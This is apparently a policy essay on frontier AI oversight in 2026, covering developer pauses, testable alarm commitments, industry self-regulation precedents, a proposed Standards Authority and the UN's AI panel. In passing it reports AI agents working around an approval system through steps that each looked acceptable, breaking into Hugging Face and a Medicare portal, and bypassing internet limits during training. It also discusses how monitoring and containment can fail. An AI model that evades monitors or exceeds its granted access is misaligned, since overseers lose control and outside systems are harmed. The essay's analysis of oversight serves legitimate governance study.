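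It is debatable whether Anthropic broke a promise. It rewrote its policy publicly, which it had always been free to do. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy overly risky models, and Freshfields' summary of that promise mentions no exception for competition. Anthropic could avoid openly contradicting the promise because it sets its own risk thresholds. Studies that count published frameworks can't detect the change, since Anthropic had one both before and after it.

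### The pauses of July to September

A few months later, developers began to pause anyway. In July, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after incidents in which the model worked around the company's approval system. Each step the model took looked acceptable, but together the steps produced a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions.

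OpenAI went further after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

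OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

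That promise was so general that a pause of two days or two months would also have satisfied it. OpenAI cited no rule that required two weeks, and it described the training pause in the past tense, so outsiders could not check it while it was under way. Safety may not have been the only motive. Several leading safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

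OpenAI's decision didn't bind its competitors. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems, during tests in which staff had accidentally given them internet access. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company disclosed that it had taken narrower steps, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

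OpenAI soon had to pause work again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly in internal safety tests.

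These decisions are the best evidence in the developers' favour. They cost money and delayed products, and no court or regulator had ordered them. In August, OpenAI also did more than any specific promise required, only weeks after the Index's reviewers had criticised weakened pledges. Developers sometimes did more than they had promised and sometimes less, so their written commitments did not reliably predict what they would do.

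People outside the companies still have little to rely on. OpenAI's pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result, and the company decided how long each would last and what standard it had to meet before restarting. The pauses also don't show that the new safeguards worked. In August OpenAI said it had designed controls so that a single compromise could not open a route to the internet, but a month later an agent found one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the controls had not yet reached that training run or were too weak.

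Developers are even harder to hold to their public support for a broader pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option in principle this year. The Future of Life Institute notes that their support depends on several companies in several countries stopping together, on terms everyone can verify. None of the three has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

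### Making one promise testable

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommend that commitments suit the companies that sign them and that the public be able to verify them, for instance through a progress report after six months.

The company said it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. It didn't specify what kind of evidence or how strong it must be, so almost any result could count as keeping the promise.

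Its new alarm procedure is much closer to something an outsider could check. The procedure applies when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". But "expected" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI promised no record that an outsider could inspect. A testable version might read:

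> Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or evaluation, the developer must log every highest-priority alert and when it was raised. Within 30 minutes of the alert, either a named employee must record why it is false, or the developer must cut off the model's access to tools and networks. Every three months, an outside evaluator must inspect 100 random alerts from the log, or all of them if there are fewer, and stage 20 unannounced break-in attempts. The evaluator must publish the number of missed deadlines and the number of undetected attempts. The developer must give 90 days' public notice before weakening any part of this rule.

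Suppose, for illustration, that a developer misses the deadline for 3% of the alerts in a long log. The chance that 100 randomly chosen alerts would include no failures is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample with no failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the developer misses the deadline for fewer than 3% of alerts.

The staged break-ins are necessary because a log contains only what the monitoring system noticed. In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach for almost eight weeks, so a perfect record of responding to alerts would have shown little about whether the system was catching breaches. Twenty staged attempts are a weaker test than 100 alerts, because a system that caught all 20 could still be missing about one in seven. The attempts need to be unannounced because a developer could otherwise cheat by warning its staff.

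OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Inspecting a sample of alerts would add little to that, but the company would have to let an outsider read sensitive logs. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could inspect the alerts, provided they were free to publish the results.

Nobody could rewrite the promise about alignment in the same way, because there is no agreed test of whether a model will behave as intended. Freedman told Axios that how long the companies' efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. For now, outsiders can check promises about alarms and containment much more easily than promises about how a model would behave if those safeguards failed.

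The notice period addresses a different weakness, which is that developers can rewrite their promises. It would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause pledge in February, but it would have given customers, employees and governments three months to object while the pledge still applied.

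## Whether self-regulation works without a regulator behind it

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had made the promise on its own, and nobody could enforce it. If it had made the promise to an association of developers, the other members might have had the right to inspect, fine or expel the company. American brokers, nuclear utilities and chemical companies have set up associations to police themselves, with very different results.

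### Why a shared reputation is not enough

Companies in a dangerous industry share a reputation. After a single reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, public support for nuclear power in the US fell to 46%, from 69% two years earlier, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Akhil Bhardwaj, who wrote the article and studies organizational disasters at the University of Bath, argues that the largest AI companies are now "hostages of one another" in the same way.

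Each company therefore gains if all of them are safe, but each also saves money by doing less. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers could each spend $100 million a year on better containment, and that each programme would cut the industry's expected losses by $300 million a year, or $50 million for each developer. If all six pay, each gets $300 million in benefits for its $100 million. But a developer that quietly drops its own programme saves $100 million and loses only $50 million, whatever the other five do. If all six drop their programmes for this reason, each ends up $200 million a year worse off than if they had all paid.

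An association can change this by penalizing a company that cheats. The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the $50 million a year that the company gains by cheating. The penalty must therefore be more than $100 million if inspectors would catch the company half the time, and more than $500 million if they would catch it one time in ten. Harsher penalties can make up for weak inspections only to a point, because a company that is free to leave will not accept a penalty larger than its membership is worth.

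Some scholars think this account is too cynical. Members of an association also learn from one another, and managers may not want to look careless in front of people they respect. If so, a code could improve behaviour without any formal penalty.

### FINRA

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is the body that Demis Hassabis and later the three companies took as their model. Mark Thomas, who supports the model, lists its main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto the body's actions (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

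The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for these firms, but most take effect only after the SEC approves them, and the SEC can change a rule on its own initiative. FINRA's staff examine members' records and can bring charges before a disciplinary panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion may shut a broker out of the industry.

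A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026) describes a case that FINRA settled in November. Examiners alleged that the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without good reason to think it knew who the customers were, and that more than 50 customers had sent in a photo of a landscape instead of an identity document. They also alleged that one account set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible market manipulation over about 18 months, and that the firm didn't investigate them in time.

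Nobody could have learned this from the firm's published policies, and outsiders would find it just as hard to learn that a frontier developer had neglected alerts about its agents. The case also shows that the system can be slow, since the failings began in January 2020, almost seven years before the fine. The $4.2 million fine may not worry a firm that was opening millions of accounts a year.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a more serious failure. In 1994 two finance professors noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its members. It made the association strengthen its enforcement and give more power to people from outside the industry. The professors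 could have embarrassed the association on their own, but forcing these changes took a regulator with authority over it.

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, while an AI equivalent might start with a handful, which could make it easier for the companies that funded it to dominate it. The article notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, and suggests that an AI body could also start as voluntary. But the brokers' voluntary system always had a regulator behind it. The SEC had supervised their association since the 1930s, and in the two decades before 1983 it directly oversaw firms that didn't join.

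American courts have also made government supervision partly a constitutional matter. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on FINRA's attempt to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. Libertarian Guide's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine* reports that the court objected to some of FINRA's power because federal oversight of it was inadequate. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsions that take effect before SEC review. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a Harvard Law Review comment on an earlier order in the case, had suggested that the dispute might revive the doctrine, which courts and academics had treated as dead.

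If Congress let a private AI body bar developers from the market, the body would probably need a federal agency to oversee it, for the same reason. A voluntary body can avoid this problem only because it has no power to bar developers.

### The nuclear institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example for people who think an industry can police itself. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and no statute gives it power over them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* explains how it came to influence them anyway.

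INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who spend around two weeks watching how people work as well as reading the procedures. INPO then rates the plant. It keeps its reports from the public so that the plant's staff will speak frankly, but it reveals the ratings at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a badly rated company hears the result in front of his peers.

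Insurance adds a financial motive. The utilities own a mutual insurer that requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires every reactor operator to help pay for an accident anywhere in the country if the damage exceeds the responsible operator's own liability cover. A utility that tolerates another's carelessness may therefore have to pay for part of the damage.

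INPO also has a regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down. In Rees's account, INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its managers, and the top executives left. Peer pressure failed until the government acted, though INPO may then have achieved a change of leadership that the NRC would have found harder to order.

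Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so their effects are hard to separate. Both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

In 1979 most of the utilities sold electricity in regions where they had no competitor, and state regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers. A utility could explain a safety improvement to another, or spend more on safety, without losing business. AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lack this advantage because they compete for the same customers. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms.

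He concludes from the nuclear case that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. INPO's history supports him, but it is one case, and the industry never tried to manage without the NRC.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry came closer to testing a code with no penalties. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But during the 1990s they assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

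In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked. They used data for 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,600 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The data came mainly from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then combined the results for each company's plants and compared the progress of members and nonmembers over time.

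"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions," a 2000 study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, found no evidence that the program had sped up environmental improvement among its members. Relative to others in their sectors, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership helps a company's reputation most when its record is poor.

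The study relies on plants' own reports of their releases, and King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the data don't capture. But the study is still strong evidence that a shared code and peer pressure are not enough by themselves.

King and Michael Barnett (2008) later found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of others. The programme seems to have protected its members' reputations without making them cleaner. This would weaken the motive that is supposed to make self-regulation work, because a company has less reason to worry about a careless rival when the rival's accidents hurt it less.

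The results were better for accidents. In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI association without penalties might do fairly well at preventing the theft of model weights, which would hurt the developer itself. It would do worse at preventing break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal, which did the developer little harm.

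In the 2000s, the American association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems, instead of letting companies grade themselves, and it published more figures on their performance. But a certifier checks whether a company has a sound process for managing risks, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, not whether the company's emissions are below a particular limit. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification helped.

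### The Standards Authority against the three precedents

According to the plan reported in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards, support outside testers, and define how the developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice. Clarifying those commitments could be useful because many are too vague for anyone to check.

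The table compares the design with the three precedents. Where it says "unknown", nobody has made the answer public.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Almost no broker that serves the public can | Not in practice, since it would lose its insurance | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Apparently yes; membership rules undecided |
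| Who checks? | FINRA's own examiners, with access to records | Teams that include staff from rival plants | Each company checked itself | Outside testers and auditors; their access to internal records is unknown |
| What happens to a company that does badly? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A poor rating, higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | No explicit penalty | Unknown |
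| Who controls the body? | A board with more public members than industry members | The utilities | The member companies | Unknown; three developers are choosing its leaders |
| Which public authority is behind it? | The SEC, which approves rules and hears appeals | The NRC, which can shut a plant | None that enforced the code, though pollution laws applied | None at the start |

On current information, the Authority looks more like Responsible Care than FINRA, although its outside auditors would be an improvement on companies assessing themselves. Much depends on details that are still unknown. If its contract let auditors read training logs and imposed large fines, the Authority could have stronger formal powers than INPO.

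The Authority's founders haven't decided who would do the testing. Some people in the working group want the Authority to test models itself because they think CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, lacks the resources to do so thoroughly. Auditors would also need to see what agents did during training to catch break-ins at that stage.

李's report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says that Meta and the developers of open models are not expected to be covered in the first round. They might be covered later if their models crossed a threshold that the Authority set. It isn't clear how a voluntary body could then make them take part. The report also quotes a skeptic who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern without solving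 the problem.

Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, was reportedly on the shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have rare expertise, but METR might need certification from the body Barnes was advising, and that body would also judge OpenAI's models. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hassabis's original design also reserved places on the board for independent experts and the open-source community.

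If the Authority had had a rule requiring OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had ignored it, the worst known penalty would have been losing its place in a body it had helped to found.

### Where else the pressure could come from

Courts, investors and insurers could give a voluntary body some power to enforce its standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises like those in the White House accord could let the Federal Trade Commission punish a company that breaks them. The same could apply to a developer that falsely claimed to follow the Authority's standards. This threat wouldn't help if the developer openly withdrew, and the commission, which answers to the president, might choose not to act.

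Investors could have more influence on safety if developers sell shares to the public. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit in January to promote independent safety audits. Fortune (2026) explained that a listed developer without outside auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if something went wrong and its share price fell. Because this threat depends on a fall in the share price, it probably wouldn't cover an intrusion in a small country that cost investors nothing.

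Insurance contributed a lot to self-regulation in the nuclear industry, but it is not yet ready to do the same for AI. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third party to tell them how likely a catastrophe is. The Authority could help by producing ratings, as INPO does. A developer with a bad rating would then pay more for insurance, provided it needed insurance. Federal law requires American reactor operators to carry it, but not frontier developers.

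Governments could also license private overseers instead of letting the industry run a single oversight body. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions of this idea. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and require to achieve safety outcomes. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, favours a similar approach he calls private governance, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters expect competition to make the overseers better and quicker than a government agency. But if developers can pick their overseers, the overseers may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees.

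In a 2026 paper, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas takes the case for delegation seriously. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the US government has too little AI expertise, and its procedures can be slow and arbitrary. Frazier also argues that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one the US government ran alone. But he warns that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in known ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may overlook.

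Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they should not replace public oversight. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

### Gadinis's alternative to a politically controlled agency

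Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who distrusts any agency that answers to the White House, would accept much of this criticism of self-regulation. He wants an independent body, rather than a federal official, to write a standard for frontier developers, and outside auditors to check that each developer has followed it.

Gadinis points out that companies already have more internal governance than critics assume. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. This spring METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four laboratories. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied structures that companies had invented. But he thinks developers cannot make this governance credible on their own. OpenAI designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, and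 the arrangement failed when the two came into conflict. He writes that California "registered the inspectors" in September, but that they have no written standard to inspect against.

His model is the reform of international accounting standards. In 2001 a new board replaced the profession's committee. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over the standards. An AI board on these lines could resist both the developers and the White House. A president who thought safety warnings were a hoax could appoint lenient enforcers, but he could not quickly rewrite the standard, and courts, states and foreign governments could keep using it.

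This is a better design than the reported one for the Standards Authority, and it may well be better than an agency under one politician's control. It still depends on the state in two ways. Companies follow accounting standards because securities laws require them to publish audited accounts, and the auditors themselves need government oversight. Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's audit work. After Enron collapsed, it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts and shredded documents, even though a rival firm's review had found Andersen's auditing system sound. Congress responded by creating a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect auditors. AI auditors chosen and paid by developers would face the same temptation to please their clients.

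The accounting profession took 28 years to give up control of its international standards, and did so only under pressure from the SEC. Other governments could put the same pressure on the Standards Authority from its first day. California or the EU, for example, could refuse to accept the Authority's certificates as evidence of compliance until its auditors could read the developers' logs and its founders no longer chose its board. Neither would need the US administration's agreement.

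## Whether a UN body could get the expertise, access and speed it needs

A UN body would avoid the conflict of interest in a developers' association, which judges its own members' products. But critics expect a UN body to be too slow, doubt that it would understand frontier models, and point out that nobody has to let it examine one.

### Thirty-two months to a first report

António Guterres launched his advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023. The Scientific Panel that his advisers recommended published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The table compares the steps in between with some models from the same years.

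| UN step | Date | Time since the previous step | Frontier model released shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres launches the advisory body | 26 October 2023 | – | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Member states agree to create a scientific panel | 22 September 2024 | 11 months | o1-preview (September 2024) |
| The General Assembly sets the Panel's terms | 26 August 2025 | 11 months | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
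| The members' terms begin | 12 February 2026 | 5½ months | OpenAI's first model treated as "High" for cyber risk (February 2026) |
| The Panel publishes its preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 4½ months | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |

By the time the UN completed each step, developers had already surpassed the models that led the field at the previous step. The Panel's report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that rate held for all 32 months, the tasks the best agents could complete became roughly 24 to 256 times longer.

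But most of the delay came from setting up the Panel. States had to agree on whether to create it, then on its terms, and then on its members, who began serving on 12 February according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members then wrote a report in less than five months. The next report won't require repeating the first 27 months.

Creating a UN body with new powers would require another slow negotiation between states. They took 11 months to go from promising a panel to passing the resolution that created it, and that panel can't tell anybody what to do. They would probably argue for longer over a body that could inspect laboratories. Guterres's one-year deadline for a risk management framework therefore seems ambitious, even though the framework would be voluntary.

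Slowness matters more for some tasks than for others. A norm that nobody should run a capable agent where it can reach strangers' computers would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now, so states can spend a year agreeing on it. Audits and penalties can also take months, but testing before release has to be faster. A tester who needed a committee's approval for each evaluation would have been too late to test any of the five models launched in the first 22 days of September 2026 (Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and three in OpenAI's GPT-6 range).

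A warning about an escaped AI agent has to arrive within hours, but once states have agreed on definitions and contacts, a duty officer can send one without much deliberation. The concern that the UN would be too slow is therefore a strong argument against UN testing, but a weak one against UN norms or a UN warning service.

The Panel can also react to events between its annual reports. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, about ten weeks after the break-in.

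Reports that are produced faster tend to get less review. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the AI Panel's creation, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the climate panel takes six or seven years over a cycle of assessments and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three, partly because experts and governments review the drafts so extensively. Oweke adds that the AI Panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise, in which a small working group would publish a preliminary draft and finalize it after consulting a wider committee of experts. The Panel did something similar in September when it released its brief as an "advance unedited version".

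### Scientists with other jobs and a borrowed staff

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The former OECD official who quotes him in IPS Journal accepts the point but concludes that governments should give an international AI body the experts and money it needs.

The UN has the experts it needs only for assessing published research. The Panel's 40 members, who include leading AI scientists, can judge whether the evidence in a developer's paper supports its conclusions. But they have other employers and meet mostly online, and testing a new model requires full-time engineers, secure computers and a lot of processing power.

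Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, access and speed. It began in 2023 as a task force with an initial £100 million, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The Panel's secretariat has only existing UN resources and whatever donors add. The Panel has named four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy) but not the amounts they gave, so outsiders can't properly compare the two budgets.

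States also tried to keep the Panel out of the UN's internal rivalries. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and donations, and that governments preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies rather than entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In practice, that office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The *FAQ* also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

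### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the Panel's first report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism of it, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has not shown that it is independent of either industry or governments. They do not oppose the idea of such a panel, and Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating it.

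They object that the report names its donors but doesn't state any conditions on the donations or include declarations of the members' interests. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They also complain that the report presents a broad consensus when 40 experts from different fields must have disagreed, and that it doesn't explain its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk.

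Their most awkward point for the Panel is that it warns that developers assess their own products, but relies heavily on results from developers and organizations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. One of their examples is the doubling time for agents' tasks quoted above. The Panel could hardly avoid this, because few other people have measured frontier models. But it could mark which findings rely on a developer's own account and explain how it allowed for that.

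The Panel has a rule on conflicts of interest, which states made stricter during the negotiations. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts, but the final resolution from the UN General Assembly requires them to. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures or set out when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

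Oweke counts four Panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Without published declarations, readers can't tell which members had an interest in which passage, though a tie to a company or donor doesn't make a finding wrong.

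Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling experts' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing AI Panel members' declarations in full, with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. They also want pooled funding, so that nobody can link one government's money to one result, and they want to separate the Panel from Gill's office, which has its own policy agenda.

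They think member states and the UN Secretariat would have to make the changes on interests and funding. The Panel may not need to wait for them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the resolution gave the Panel no rules of procedure, so its chairs have to write them. The chairs could probably start by asking every Panel member to publish a declaration of interests.

The September brief led to a sharper disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of alignment. They attribute it instead to a company that gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and failed to contain them. In their view, the agents did what the company had built them to do, and the company should be held liable. The Panel had discussed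 liability in its brief but found it hard to apply to advanced AI because of questions such as who caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care.

The critics are right that OpenAI chose the test and built the enclosure. But even if the company were liable, its engineers would still need to know how to build a better enclosure, and a court would need evidence of what a careful developer could have done. The two approaches complement each other more than the article suggests. The dispute also shows that a panel can influence policy even with no power to prescribe it, because readers who blame the model will want different rules from readers who blame the company.

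### How Britain's institute lost early access and got it back

To evaluate a model thoroughly, an outside tester needs a copy with fewer safeguards, some weeks to work on it and, to investigate incidents during training, the developer's logs. If the tester has only the version customers use, and it refuses to write attack code, the tester learns how well the refusals work but not what the model could do once somebody got around them. Only the developer can give a tester the copy, the time and the logs, and its government can forbid it to do so.

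The American government did this to Britain in September 2026. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI was still cooperating, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

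On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official explained to Politico that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy can't have been a complete ban, because the institute had tested Astra only weeks earlier.

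It is less certain whether the White House was also behind the Mythos decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was. ITPro doesn't make that connection, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

The administration reversed its policy after about three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported the change on 12 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it in a speech the same day. He had lobbied for it, and he credited the king's recent meeting with AI leaders with bringing ministers and executives together. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

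He has reason to be cautious, because each test still needs the developer's consent and at least the White House's tolerance.

A UN tester would need the same permissions and would have less to bargain with. Britain is a close American ally with a respected institute, and it still lost access. The United States would have a further reason to refuse a UN team, because the team might include people from rival countries who could learn how to copy or attack a model. China would presumably object to UN testing of its own developers' models for the same reason.

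Supporters of the UN can reply that national institutes could test the models, while a UN body only checked their methods and passed on the results. Developers would then not have to hand their models to an international team. But a government could still stop its institute from sharing an embarrassing result, so even this arrangement would require the countries where the developers are based to commit to sharing results.

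### What made the climate, nuclear and aviation bodies work

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concludes from the IPCC's experience that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. The IPCC could provide that picture because climate scientists in many countries take their own measurements and publish them, so no company or government controls the evidence. Governments also help choose the questions and approve each summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the result.

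The AI Panel differs from the IPCC in that developers hold much of the evidence it needs and governments don't approve its text. Without government approval, it can write more freely and quickly than the IPCC, but a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it more easily. The IPCC's line-by-line approval also lets governments soften the wording, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate policy has become more political.

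People who want inspectors usually cite the IAEA as the model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. The material is hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh it and compare their measurements with a plant's records. They also seal containers and install cameras. The agency assumes that about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how large a discrepancy it has to detect.

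A model's weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original, so inspectors couldn't detect a copy by checking that the original was still there. They could count the specialized chips and data centres that developers use for training, since these are large and expensive and use a lot of electricity. Such a count might reveal an undeclared training run, but it wouldn't show whether a declared one was safe. For example, OpenAI's computers would have passed this kind of inspection on the day its agent entered the Medicare portal.

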